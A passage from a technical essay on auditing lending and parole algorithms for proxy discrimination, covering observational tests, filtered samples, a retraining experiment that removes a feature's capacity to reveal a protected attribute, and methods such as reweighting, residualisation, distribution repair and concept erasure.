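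With enough data, lasso gives exactly the right answers in cases A and B. It can fail badly when P and T predict Y about equally well. In the population halfway between the two cases, Y differs by 0.24 between people with different P and by 0.246 between people with different T. With a sample of 1,000 people and a penalty strong enough to leave only one feature in the model, which feature remains is largely a matter of chance. The auditor then reports that either all or none of P's coefficient came through T, when the true share is half.

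### Filtered samples

Most records cover only people who passed some earlier decision. In Tschantz's parole example, the board has reconviction data only for the prisoners it released. A lender likewise sees defaults only on loans it made.

Suppose a lender in case A interviewed every applicant with P=1 and no one else, and the interviews screened out half of those who would have defaulted. Of every 100 applicants with T=1 and P=1, 60 would have defaulted. The lender turns away 30 of them, which leaves 70 borrowers, of whom 30 (43%) default. Among borrowers with T=1 and P=0, the default rate is still 60%.

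| Gap between people with different P | All applicants | After the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, within T=1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Case A, within T=0 | 0 | −0.124 |
| Case B, within each T group | 0.24 | 0.069 |

In case A, the interviews create an association between P and default that is unrelated to T, so T no longer screens off P from default. In case B, the interviews hide most of a real association between P and default.

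Whether this counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the firm trained its model on the same filtered loans, the training data contained the same distorted associations. The test then correctly describes why P was useful to the algorithm, but gives a wrong picture of applicants in general. To learn about applicants, the lender would have to approve a small random share of those it would normally refuse. Tschantz makes a similar point about parole. Without actually releasing people, it would be very difficult to calculate what the reconviction rate would be if the board released everyone. Weighting the existing records doesn't solve this if they contain nobody like the people the lender turned away.

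The auditor can also introduce a filter that was not applied to the algorithm's training data. Chalavadi and colleagues used records from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US pandemic loan scheme for small businesses, in which only about a quarter of borrowers had disclosed their race. Greenwald and colleagues needed photographs, so they studied only borrowers they could match to a LinkedIn profile. If the borrowers in the subset differ from the rest in ways related to both P and Y, the test can give a wrong answer about the training data too. A simple check, which doesn't require T, is to compare the outcome gap in the subset with the gap in the full training data. If the two gaps differ greatly, the subset is a poor guide to the full data, though it can still be a poor guide when they are similar.

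### Many features and small groups

No test works without assumptions if the auditor also holds fixed a continuous feature such as income, as Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an artificial example that shows why. In an audit, P could be the digit in the thirtieth decimal place of a person's income plus a random number, and Y could be the same digit plus another, unrelated random number. P and Y will look strongly related among people with almost identical incomes. But someone who knew the exact income, and which digit was used, would learn nothing more about Y from P.

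Shah and Peters prove that every test has a similar weakness. For any data in which P matters, they can construct a nearly identical distribution in which distant digits of X′ contain the information in P, so P adds nothing. A test that detects the real dependence will also report a false one in the constructed data.

The theorem doesn't apply when the auditor holds fixed only a two-valued T, or only a few features with a small number of categories each, because the auditor can then test each group separately.

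Lenders' data do not contain information hidden in the thirtieth decimal place, and He and colleagues doubt that the theorem explains why such tests so often fail in practice. They attribute false findings of dependence to errors in estimating how P and Y vary with the features held fixed. In the three-step test from the previous section, for example, the product of two mean squared errors must be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. These are the errors in predicting P and Y, measured against the true averages for people with the same T and X′. With 10,000 records, the product would be small enough if both errors were well below 0.01, for instance. If the errors are too large, the auditor may find that P has predictive power of its own when it has none, and so pass a proxy as legitimate.

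One way to avoid these predictions is to compare similar people directly. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a method that would work like this in an audit:

1. Put people with the same T and similar X′ into small groups, without looking at P or Y.
2. Measure the association between P and Y within the groups.
3. Shuffle the values of P within each group many times, and count how often the shuffled data show an association at least as strong.

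If T and X′ account for the whole relationship, shuffling should make little difference. This assumes that people in the same group have nearly the same chances of each value of P, or of Y. Smaller groups make this more plausible but leave fewer people to compare within each group. Chen and colleagues prove that even pairs can be used with only a limited loss of power if the relationships change smoothly with X′. However, close matches are scarce when the model has hundreds of features.

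When the protected group is rare, the danger is instead that a legitimate feature will look like a proxy. Suppose that T=1 for 3% of the population instead of half, and everything else is as in case B. A sample of 1,000 people contains about 30 with T=1, about 27 with P=1 and 3 with P=0. The true gap between these two subgroups is 0.24, but its standard error is about 0.29, so the auditor will usually find no significant association and may conclude that T screens off P. An auditor who tests the small group separately should report a confidence interval. Even an estimate equal to the true gap would have an interval from about −0.32 to 0.80, which is compatible with both a pure proxy and a wholly legitimate feature.

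### Associations in the data that the model does not use

Even a perfect result describes only the data. Sharma draws the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy as a diagram that connects the feature, the protected attribute and the outcome, and the model's prediction Ŷ does not appear in it. (The data also leave open which causal process produced them.)

A model may ignore a feature that the test identifies as a proxy. In case A, for example, a lender might use an algorithm that limits the number of features, and the algorithm might leave out P. The auditor can rule this out by measuring the model's use of P.

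Conversely, a firm can use a feature as a proxy even though the feature predicts the outcome for independent reasons. Tschantz notes that someone who wants to exclude a group can write the model by hand, or choose an algorithm that uses P whether or not it improves accuracy. In case B, a lender might raise the predicted risk for P=1 to keep people with T=1 away. The test would correctly show that P's usefulness has nothing to do with T, but it would not reveal the lender's reason for using P.

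An auditor can detect some of these cases by comparing how much the model uses P with how much P improves its predictions. A model that predicts as accurately as possible from P alone would change its prediction by 0.24 when P changes. If the lender's model changes it by 0.40, accuracy cannot explain the other 0.16. But a lender with the same motive could leave the change at 0.24, and then the auditor would need evidence about the lender's intentions.

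### Dependence on the prediction task

Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's definition is "target-dependent" and that, under it, P does not count as a proxy if it predicts Y at all among people with the same T, however closely P tracks T. Sharma therefore prefers a measure of capacity and uses it to decide which features to adjust.

The second complaint is right about an all-or-nothing definition, but reporting the share of P's coefficient that comes through T answers it. The dependence on the outcome is easier to defend. A zip code may predict loan defaults because it reveals race, and flood damage because it indicates which houses are near a river. It can predict race equally well in both cases, but an auditor's explanation of why the flood damage model uses zip code should not depend on what zip code reveals about borrowers.

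It requires screening features again for each outcome, and it can also be slow. Lenders may wait years to learn who defaults, but they can measure capacity before making any loans.

A badly chosen outcome can also make a proxy look legitimate. In Tschantz's parole example, the board wants to predict reoffending but has data only on reconviction, which misses people who are never caught and includes some who are innocent. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, zip code will predict reconviction among people of the same race, even if it doesn't predict reoffending. The auditor would find that zip code has predictive power of its own, although part of that power comes from policing. Repeating the test with a different measure of the outcome, such as reports from victims, could reveal the problem.

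## The experimental test: retraining without the proxy's capacity

An auditor can also test directly whether P's capacity causes its use, by changing the capacity and seeing whether the use changes too. Tschantz briefly proposes giving the learning algorithm some datasets in which P reveals T and some in which it doesn't. If the resulting models use P only when P reveals T, then P's capacity causes its use.

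### The protocol

Tschantz leaves the details open, but he describes a related experiment that randomly assigns whole datasets to a treatment group or a control group. Applying that design here gives the following steps:

1. Draw many training sets from the population, or from the firm's records.
2. Assign each training set at random to one of two groups, or arms.
3. In one arm, alter the data so that P no longer reveals T, and check that this has worked. Leave the data in the other arm alone.
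4. Train the firm's algorithm on every training set, with the same settings and without T.
5. Measure how much each model uses P, in the same way and on the same people.
6. Compare the use of P in the two arms.

In cases A and B, for example, an auditor could do step 3 by giving more weight to people whose P and T differ, until all four combinations of P and T are equally common. In case A, half the people at each value of P would then have T=1, so a model trained on P alone would predict 0.45 for everyone, and its use of P would fall from 0.24 to 0. In case B, the model's use of P would stay at 0.24. Other ways of removing the proxy's capacity can give different results, as the next section explains.

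The unit of this experiment is the dataset, not the person, so training the algorithm on a million loans produces one model and one measurement of proxy use. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, likewise does not count its 200 test questions as 200 independent training runs.

Few auditors will have twenty separate datasets from the same population. They can draw random resamples of the firm's records instead, but these will all reflect the peculiarities of those records. If the firm has only 1,000 loans, and P happens to predict default better among them than in the population, it will do so in most resamples too. By training on more resamples, the auditor can learn more about how the algorithm treats these records, but not about the population.

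### Why the auditor has to retrain

Training many models is expensive, so an auditor might prefer to disable P in the finished model. Tschantz describes several ways to do this, such as leaving P blank or giving everyone the average value. These methods show how the model's use of P affects its predictions. In both cases A and B, the average prediction is 0.192 higher for people with T=1 than for those with T=0. If the auditor gives everyone a P of 0.5, a linear model predicts 0.45 for everyone, and the difference disappears in both cases.

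The auditor learns that using P produces the whole difference between the groups, but not why the algorithm gave P a role. Cases A and B differ in their training data, but their finished models are identical, so no experiment on the finished model alone could tell the cases apart.

Retraining doesn't help if the auditor removes too much of the feature's information. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measure a feature's importance by deleting or shuffling it and training a new model. This shows how much the algorithm needs the feature, but deleting or shuffling the feature removes all its information about the outcome, including any unrelated to T.

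### Measuring use

The simplest measure of use is the average change in the prediction when the auditor changes P and leaves the other inputs alone. This average is 0.24 in cases A and B. Opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out, as they can in a regression, unless the auditor averages the absolute changes.

The coefficient on P equals the average change in a linear model without interactions, but not in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. With a logistic coefficient of 1, a one-unit increase in P raises a predicted probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 5% to only 12.5%. So if removing capacity also shifts the model's predictions up or down, the average change can differ even when the coefficient stays the same.

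In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick replace each person's value for an input with one drawn at random from the population. They imagine a moving company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are strongly correlated. The model accepts 20% of women. Randomising gender doesn't change that figure, but randomising lifting ability raises it, so the model disadvantages women through lifting ability, not gender.

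With this method, the auditor has to choose which predictions to look at. In case A, randomising P lowers the average prediction for people with T=1 from 0.546 to 0.45 and raises it for people with T=0 from 0.354 to 0.45. The average for the whole population stays at 0.45, so an auditor who looked only at that would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use P.

Some models make random choices, which creates another disagreement. Suppose a model tosses a coin for each applicant and approves those with P=1 on heads and those with P=0 on tails. For any one toss, changing P reverses the decision, yet everyone has a 50% chance of approval whatever their P. Tschantz suggests that holding the toss fixed suits a concern with how the model treats individuals, while comparing the chances suits a concern with groups.

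All these measures hold the other inputs fixed. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) instead lets them change in response to P and measures P's total effect on the prediction. Suppose a model adds 0.24 to the predicted risk of people in a certain area. Living there also lowers housing costs, for which the model subtracts 0.24. Changing only the zip code on an application to one in that area raises the prediction by 0.24, but moving there has a total effect of 0. If the model ignored zip code and used only housing costs, changing the zip code on the application would not affect the prediction, but moving would have a total effect of −0.24.

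Kilbertus and colleagues count a model as free of proxy discrimination if the total effect is 0, and they propose setting the weight on P so that the two effects cancel. That may be a reasonable goal for someone designing a model. For the experimental test, the effect of editing P alone is the better measure, because calculating a total effect requires knowing how zip codes affect people's lives, and because a model can have a total effect without using P at all.

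Many auditors measure a model's use of a feature with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Some versions change the feature's value, as above. Others condition on the value, so they also count what it reveals about other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditioning version gave some credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with the model's inputs.

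The conditioning version is a poor choice here because the credit it gives P depends on P's correlation with other inputs as well as on how the model uses P. If altering the data also weakened that correlation, P's credit could fall even though the new model used P exactly as the old one did.

Researchers still disagree about which version is better in general, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts. The main objection to changing one feature alone is that it can create impossible people, such as the retired children that *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions. The training data include no one like them, so the model's predictions for them may be unreliable. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, changing one feature alone made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on two correlated features than on uncorrelated features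 with the same true effect.

Removing P's capacity could bias the comparison between the arms, because it may add rare combinations of features to the training data or give them more weight. The models trained on that data would then handle such combinations better. An auditor can limit the problem by measuring how much the models use P only on people for whom either value of P would be plausible, given their other features.

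### Randomness between training runs

Two models trained with the same algorithm rarely use P to exactly the same degree. Their training sets differ by chance, and many algorithms also make random choices, such as the initial weights of a neural network. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this variation between models from the error that comes from measuring a feature's effect on a limited number of people. Measuring on more people reduces only the measurement error. In the paper's simulations, using training data instead of fresh data to measure the effect made little difference to the bias.

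Suppose each training set in case A contains 1,000 people and the algorithm fits P by least squares. The use of P would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.24 in the unaltered arm, and within about 0.05 of 0 in the altered arm. The altered arm varies more because its result depends heavily on the 100 or so people whose P and T differ.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference between the arms. Suppose the auditor trains three models in each arm, and all three in the unaltered arm use P more than any of the three in the altered arm. If removing capacity made no difference, random assignment was equally likely to produce any of the 20 ways of dividing six models into two arms of three. Only one of those puts the three models that use P most in the unaltered arm, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

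With ten models in each arm, there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty models between the arms, so complete separation gives a p-value of about 0.000005. The test is exact and doesn't assume any particular distribution for the measurements.

These p-values apply if the auditor decided in advance to look only for a fall in use. An auditor who wants to detect either a fall or a rise has to double them. With three runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is then 0.10. With four, it is about 0.03 (2/70), because there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four.

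The auditor needs no further training runs to calculate the p-value, because the test only relabels existing models. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes a test that requires a new classifier for each permutation, because each permutation changes the training labels. If there are too many arrangements to list, the auditor can sample them. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the formula (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of other arrangements sampled and b is the number of those with a more extreme result. If none of 999 sampled arrangements is more extreme, the p-value is 0.001.

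The auditor can train one model on the original version of each dataset and another on the altered version. Analysing the difference within each pair removes much of the variation between datasets. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tests these differences by flipping their signs in every possible combination. If proxy use falls in all ten pairs, the one-sided p-value is 1/1,024. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, so the auditor needs at least five pairs to get below 0.05.

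Testing many features raises the number of false findings. An auditor who tests 30 features at the 5% level should expect 1.5 of them to look like proxies even if capacity never matters. The same paper uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. For 30 features, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0017, which takes at least six runs per arm even in a one-sided test.

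A small p-value shows that capacity makes some difference, but not how much. To estimate the size of the difference, the auditor can average proxy use across the models in each arm and calculate a confidence interval, as *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) does for several explanation methods. In the altered arm of case A, a typical 95% interval would extend about 0.12 either side of the average with three runs, and about 0.04 with ten. Three runs can therefore show that use fell, but not whether it fell to zero or only by half. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for similar comparisons in reinforcement learning.

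### Four possible results

When the auditor removes P's capacity, the model's use of P can vanish, shrink, stay the same or grow. The table gives an example of each, using the weighting method described above. The halfway population is the one from the observational test in which T raises the rate of Y=1 by 15 percentage points and P raises it by 12. In the last row, P raises the rate by 30 points and T lowers it by 7.5.

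| Result | Example | Use with capacity | Use without capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Case A | 0.24 | 0 |
| Shrinks | Halfway population | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Stays the same | Case B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Grows | P and T have opposite effects | 0.24 | 0.30 |

If the algorithm no longer uses P, it used P only because P revealed T. In practice, use will rarely fall to exactly zero. As Tschantz notes, some algorithms use any feature that has even a slight association with the outcome, and a finite dataset always contains some slight associations. If the auditor averages the size of the change regardless of direction, these chance effects don't cancel out. With 1,000 people, the average in the altered arm of case A would be about 0.04. To find out how much use to expect by chance, the auditor can replace P with a randomly generated feature and retrain the algorithm.

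If the model uses P less after retraining, the capacity explains part of the original use, provided that the auditor removed all of the capacity. Incomplete removal in case A would produce the same result. The auditor should therefore report how well P still predicts T in the altered data. This is preferably tested with a flexible model, because a method that removes the correlation between P and T may leave a more complicated relationship.

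If use of P stays the same after retraining, the algorithm would have used P just as much without its capacity to stand in for the protected attribute. This is the result to hope for if P is a legitimate feature. It can also mean that the removal failed, or that P was useful for a second reason that was sufficient by itself.

If use grows, P's capacity was making it less useful, as in the earlier example of a coefficient that rises when the auditor adds T. This is a causal effect of capacity on use, but it is hardly what people mean by proxy discrimination. (The section on credit and insurance scores discusses a possible example involving age.)

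### Intent and the choice of algorithm

The experiment tests only the learning algorithm. Tschantz points out that it does not check whether the decision-maker chose that algorithm in order to exploit the proxy, so he considers the experiment better suited to unintentional proxy discrimination than to intentional proxy discrimination.

Suppose a lender wants fewer borrowers with T=1 and writes a scoring rule that adds 0.24 to the predicted risk of anyone with P=1. The rule doesn't learn from data, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The use of P is 0.24 in both arms, so the test gives this lender the same result as the innocent lender in case B. This is a serious gap because Prince and Schwarcz, in a passage Tschantz quotes, say that intentional proxy discrimination "clearly violates most anti-discrimination laws".

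A more careful lender could try a hundred combinations of algorithms and features and keep the one that rejects the most people with T=1. An auditor who retrained only the winning combination would miss this. If software ran the search, the auditor can treat the search as part of the algorithm and repeat it on every training set. Once P lost its capacity as a proxy, it would no longer help to reject people with T=1, so the search would be less likely to choose a combination that includes it. But if a manager made the choice, the auditor can't rerun it and needs documents or testimony instead.

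If the retrained model no longer uses P, that doesn't show whether the lender intended to use P as a proxy for T either. The lender may not have known that P revealed T, or may have chosen an ordinary algorithm expecting it to find proxies for T.

### Two features with the same information

If two features carry the same information about T, disabling one makes the algorithm rely more on the other. Suppose the lender in case A adds a feature Q, such as the applicant's school. Q also equals T for 90% of the people in each half of the population, and its errors are unrelated to P's. A model trained on both features gives each a coefficient of 0.146.

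| | Use of P | Use of Q | Difference in average prediction between T groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.234 |
| P's capacity removed | 0 | 0.24 | 0.192 |
| Capacity of both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model stops using P when the auditor removes P's capacity and retrains, which correctly identifies P as a proxy. But the new model relies more on Q, and the difference between the T groups falls by less than a fifth. An auditor who measured only the use of P might think the firm could solve the problem by dealing with P. Measuring the use of every feature in both arms would reveal the shift to Q.

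The test can also miss a proxy entirely. If the algorithm keeps only one of the two features, and that feature happens to be Q, the model doesn't use P in either arm. The next version of the model, trained on slightly different data, may use P instead.

Hooker and Mentch found the same compensation when they deleted or shuffled one of two correlated features and retrained. The new model relied more on the other feature, so both features looked less important than they were. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of features together and retrain. An auditor can remove the capacity for pairs of features in the same way, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty features form 435 pairs, not counting larger groups. It makes sense to start with features that predict T in similar ways, such as zip code and school.

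Measuring use has a similar problem, because changing one feature at a time can miss features that the model uses. Datta, Sen and Zick consider a model that gives a positive result only to people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone or income alone has no effect, but changing both does. They also trained a model on census data and found that, for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature affected the result. They therefore also measure the influence of sets of features. In an audit, this would help with a model that rejects anyone who has P=1 or Q=1, because changing P alone doesn't change the result for an applicant who has both.

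### Two sufficient reasons for using P

An algorithm can also use P for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Many lenders use scorecards, which assign points to features. Suppose an algorithm builds a scorecard by giving 10 points to any feature with an outcome gap of at least 0.10 and ignoring the rest. In the halfway population, P has an outcome gap of 0.24, half of which comes through T. Removing P's capacity reduces the gap to 0.12, which is still above the threshold, so P gets 10 points in both arms.

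Capacity alone would also have been enough for the model to use P, but the auditor would conclude that capacity had nothing to do with it. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough. The usual example is a prisoner shot by two marksmen at once, when either shot alone would have killed him.

To detect this, the auditor needs four arms, because the test also has to remove P's own link to the outcome, for instance by replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones that depend only on T.

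| | P's own link kept | P's own link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity kept | Gap 0.24, 10 points | Gap 0.12, 10 points |
| Capacity removed | Gap 0.12, 10 points | Gap 0, 0 points |

P loses its points only when both reasons are gone, so either reason was enough to keep them. The problem doesn't arise with least squares in this example, because the coefficient on P changes in proportion to the gap. It is most likely with algorithms that make all-or-nothing decisions about features, and with measures that record whether the model uses P but not how much.

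### Access to the algorithm and to records of T

The observational test requires only data, but the experimental test also requires the firm's training data and its full procedure for building the model, including how it cleaned the data, selected features and chose settings. A regulator might be able to demand these, but an outside researcher who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot run the test. The researcher could retrain a similar algorithm instead, but the firm's algorithm might respond differently to P's capacity.

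The auditor also depends on the firm's honesty. Datta and colleagues, who look for proxies in a model's intermediate calculations, assume that the firm cooperates and provides accurate information. A dishonest firm could hand over a different algorithm from the one it uses. To check for this, the auditor can train the algorithm it received on the unaltered data and compare the predictions with those of the model in use. If the firm was honest, the two sets of predictions should agree about as closely as those from two training runs of the same algorithm normally do.

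Finally, the auditor needs T for step 3, even though the algorithm never receives it, and errors in the auditor's record of T bias the result just as they do in the observational test. In case A, if the record is wrong for a random 10% of people, weighting the data by it reduces the use of P only to 0.146, the same as the gap that remains in the observational test. Checking the altered data against the same record would not reveal the problem, because P would no longer predict the recorded T but would still predict the real one.

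## Ways to remove capacity, and how the choice changes the answer

The experimental test requires altering the data so that P no longer reveals T. Tschantz warns that there is no canonical way to do this, and that the choice of method can determine whether the experiment finds causation.

P, T and Y are all connected, so an auditor can't change one link and keep everything else the same. In case A, P predicts Y only because it reveals T. If the auditor breaks the link between P and T without changing how Y depends on them, P stops predicting Y. To keep P predictive after breaking that link, the auditor has to make Y depend on P in a new way.

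The first option suits the experiment better. Capacity is a relation between P and T, so an experiment on capacity shouldn't also change how outcomes depend on them. The altered data should satisfy Pr[P, T] = Pr[P] × Pr[T] and leave Pr[Y | P, T] unchanged. A model retrained on P alone should then learn an outcome gap of 0 in case A and 0.24 in case B.

| Method | What the auditor does | Gap, case A | Gap, case B |
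|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle P | Deals out everyone's values of P at random | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle P within outcomes | Does the same, but only among people with the same Y | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Keep one group | Drops everyone with T=0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Reweight | Gives more weight to people whose P and T differ | 0 | 0.24 |
| Subtract the group mean | Replaces P with its distance from the average P in the person's T group | 0 (linear model only) | 0.24 (linear model only) |
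| Repair the distribution | Gives both T groups the same distribution of P, by rank | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flip values | Changes some people's P until half of each T group has P=1 | 0 | 0.05 |

### Shuffling

Shuffling P across everyone also removes any information unrelated to T. The gap is 0 in both cases, so the auditor would wrongly call P a proxy in case B.

Shuffling P only among people with the same outcome would lead the auditor to clear a pure proxy in case A. This shuffle preserves P's value for predicting Y and removes most of the capacity, as the slope of T on P falls from 0.80 to 0.07 in case A and 0.05 in case B. But it doesn't change the share of people with P=1 in each outcome class, so the gap has to stay at 0.24 in both cases.

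The shuffling creates a link between P and Y. Among people with T=1 in case A, the outcome gap between those with P=1 and P=0 rises from 0 to 0.23. An auditor who checked only whether P still predicted T would not notice this link.

### Keeping one group

One method is to train the model only on people with the same T, so that no feature can reveal differences in T. The Federal Reserve did this when it estimated credit-scoring models on white borrowers only, as a later section describes. The method gives the right answers in cases A and B.

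Keeping only people with T=1 halves the sample, and only a tenth of those who remain have P=0, so the gap is as hard to estimate as it is within one group in the observational test.

The result also applies only to the group the auditor kept. If P predicts default strongly among people with T=1 and weakly among the rest, the model's use of P will change when the auditor drops one group, even if capacity has nothing to do with it. The auditor can reduce this problem by running the experiment on each group separately and averaging the results, weighted by group size.

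### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps everyone but changes how much each person counts in training. A person with T=t and P=p gets the weight

w = Pr[T=t] × Pr[P=p] / Pr[T=t, P=p].

The numerator is how common the combination would be if P and T were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In cases A and B, the weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for people whose P and T match, and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the others. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the weighted data. The weights depend only on P and T, so the rate of Y=1 within each combination stays the same. The next section proves that this makes the retrained model agree with the observational test.

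Uneven weights make estimates less precise, because a few people have a large influence on the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. As a share of the original sample, it is 1 divided by the average squared weight:

1 / (0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) = 0.36.

So 1,000 weighted records give about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the algorithm doesn't accept weights, the auditor can randomly discard records from the more common combinations until all four are equally common, but this leaves only 200 of the 1,000.

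The loss grows quickly as P tracks T more closely. When both P and T split the population in half and match for a share q of people, the effective share is 4q(1 − q). It is 36% when they match for 90% of people, 4% when they match for 99%, and 0 when they always match. In that last case, nobody's P and T differ, so the data contain no information about what P would predict without T, and no choice of weights can supply it.

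The Adult census data come close to this. Only one of the nearly 20,000 people with the value "Husband" is a woman, although women make up about 33% of the dataset. To make husbands as likely to be female as everyone else, the auditor would have to count that woman about 6,500 times. Her record, which may well be a typing error, would then supply a third of what the algorithm learned about husbands.

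These weights differ from the ones used in a common fairness technique, which make Y independent of T but leave P's capacity almost unchanged. An auditor who used those weights by mistake in case B would see the gap fall from 0.24 to 0.09, which would make a legitimate feature look like a proxy.

### Subtracting the group mean

Many researchers remove an unwanted variable by fitting a linear regression of each feature on that variable and subtracting the prediction from the feature. This is called residualisation or confound regression. When T is binary, this means subtracting from each person's P the average P of their T group, which is 0.9 for T=1 and 0.1 for T=0 in cases A and B.

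| Group | Share of population | Original P | New value of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=1, P=1 | 45% | 1 | 0.1 |
| T=1, P=0 | 5% | 0 | −0.9 |
| T=0, P=1 | 5% | 1 | 0.9 |
| T=0, P=0 | 45% | 0 | −0.1 |

The new feature averages 0 in both T groups, so its correlation with T is exactly 0. A linear model trained on it gets a coefficient of 0 in case A and 0.24 in case B, as it should.

But each of the four values belongs to only one T group. A decision tree, which splits data at cut-off points, can recover everyone's T by cutting at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The original P predicted T correctly for only 90% of people, so the removal has increased P's capacity to predict T. In case A, the tree would predict 0.60 for everyone with T=1 and 0.30 for everyone with T=0, which would raise the average difference between the groups from 0.192 to 0.30.

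The auditor's measurement of use also becomes ambiguous. Changing the new feature from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the tree's prediction by 0.30. But changing the original P from 0 to 1 for someone with T=1 moves the new feature from −0.9 to 0.1, which doesn't change the prediction. In effect, the auditor has given the algorithm T and is now running the test for substituting described earlier.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found this problem in ordinary datasets. To see how bad it could get, they treated the outcome itself as the variable to remove. In data on bank customers, the removal raised a small decision tree's score from 0.75 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the typical feature still had a correlation of 0.99 with its original version. They then repeated the test with features shuffled beforehand to contain no information about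 the outcome. The score still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, so the removal itself must have added that information. Across ten datasets, decision trees improved on eight and random forests on seven.

It also happened with a more realistic choice of variable. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from the speech of 126 people and removed the effect of depression, which often accompanies it. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features first. All of these features were continuous, so the four values in the table above can't explain the leak. Hamdan and colleagues attribute it to features whose distributions have different shapes in different groups, because subtracting an average moves a distribution without changing its shape. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports a small improvement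 after removing sex, age and education, and likewise concludes that they had leaked into the predictions.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied the same subtraction in automated text scores, where it is meant to remove the influence of surface features such as length. They note that even when the linear correlation with such features is low after the subtraction, traces of them may remain that a nonlinear model could use. An auditor should therefore use this method only if the firm's model is linear.

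### Repairing the distribution

Making the whole distribution of P the same in both groups, and not just its average, prevents this kind of leak. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, do this by rank:

1. Rank each person's P among people with the same T.
2. For each rank, find the value of P that people at that rank have in each T group.
3. Take the median of those values (with two groups, the midpoint) and give it to everyone at that rank.

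In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a new score of 625. People keep their rank within their group, but the score no longer reveals their sex.

In cases A and B, many people share the same value of P, so the auditor has to break ties at random. The repaired feature is 0 for 10% of each T group, 0.5 for 80% and 1 for 10%. In case A, the rate of Y=1 is 45% at every value of the repaired feature. In case B, the rates are 33%, 45% and 57%, so the gap between people with values 0 and 1 is still 24 percentage points. The repair gives the right answers, but most people now have the middle value, which makes the gap harder to estimate.

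An auditor who needs P to stay binary might choose a different target and flip values until half of each group has P=1. The auditor would change P from 1 to 0 for 20% of the population, all with T=1, and from 0 to 1 for another 20%, all with T=0. This removes P's capacity, as before, but in case B it gives so many people the wrong value of P that the gap falls to 0.048. The auditor would conclude that 80% of P's use came from its capacity, when none of it did.

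Feldman and colleagues also offer partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way. For a binary feature, stopping halfway doesn't reduce capacity at all, so an auditor can't use it to see how a model's use of P falls as capacity falls. In cases A and B, 40% of the population would have the value 0.75, all of them with T=1, and another 40% would have 0.25, all with T=0. The remaining 20% would be evenly split between T=1 and T=0. A decision tree could still predict T correctly for 90% of people, as it could before the repair.

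The method requires a feature whose values have a meaningful order, which zip codes don't have. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data before repairing it. An auditor could replace each zip code with a number, such as its average house price, but would then be testing a different feature.

Full repair can also make the model much less accurate. In the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, the share of correct predictions (averaged over the two outcomes) fell only from about 74% to 72%. In German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the data rather than the method. An auditor who saw such a drop would need to check whether the repaired features still predicted the outcome among people of the same age.

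### Concept erasure

Language models and other neural networks represent each input as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Information about sex or race can be spread over hundreds of these numbers, so there is no single P to alter. Concept erasure transforms the whole embedding to remove information about one attribute.

Most methods aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict T from the transformed embedding. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that this is equivalent to zero covariance between T and every number in the embedding. An early method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict T and deletes the direction it uses, until no such classifier works. LEACE achieves linear guardedness in one step while changing the embedding as little as possible.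 Unlike subtracting the group mean, LEACE applies the same transformation to everyone, so the auditor doesn't need to know T for new people.

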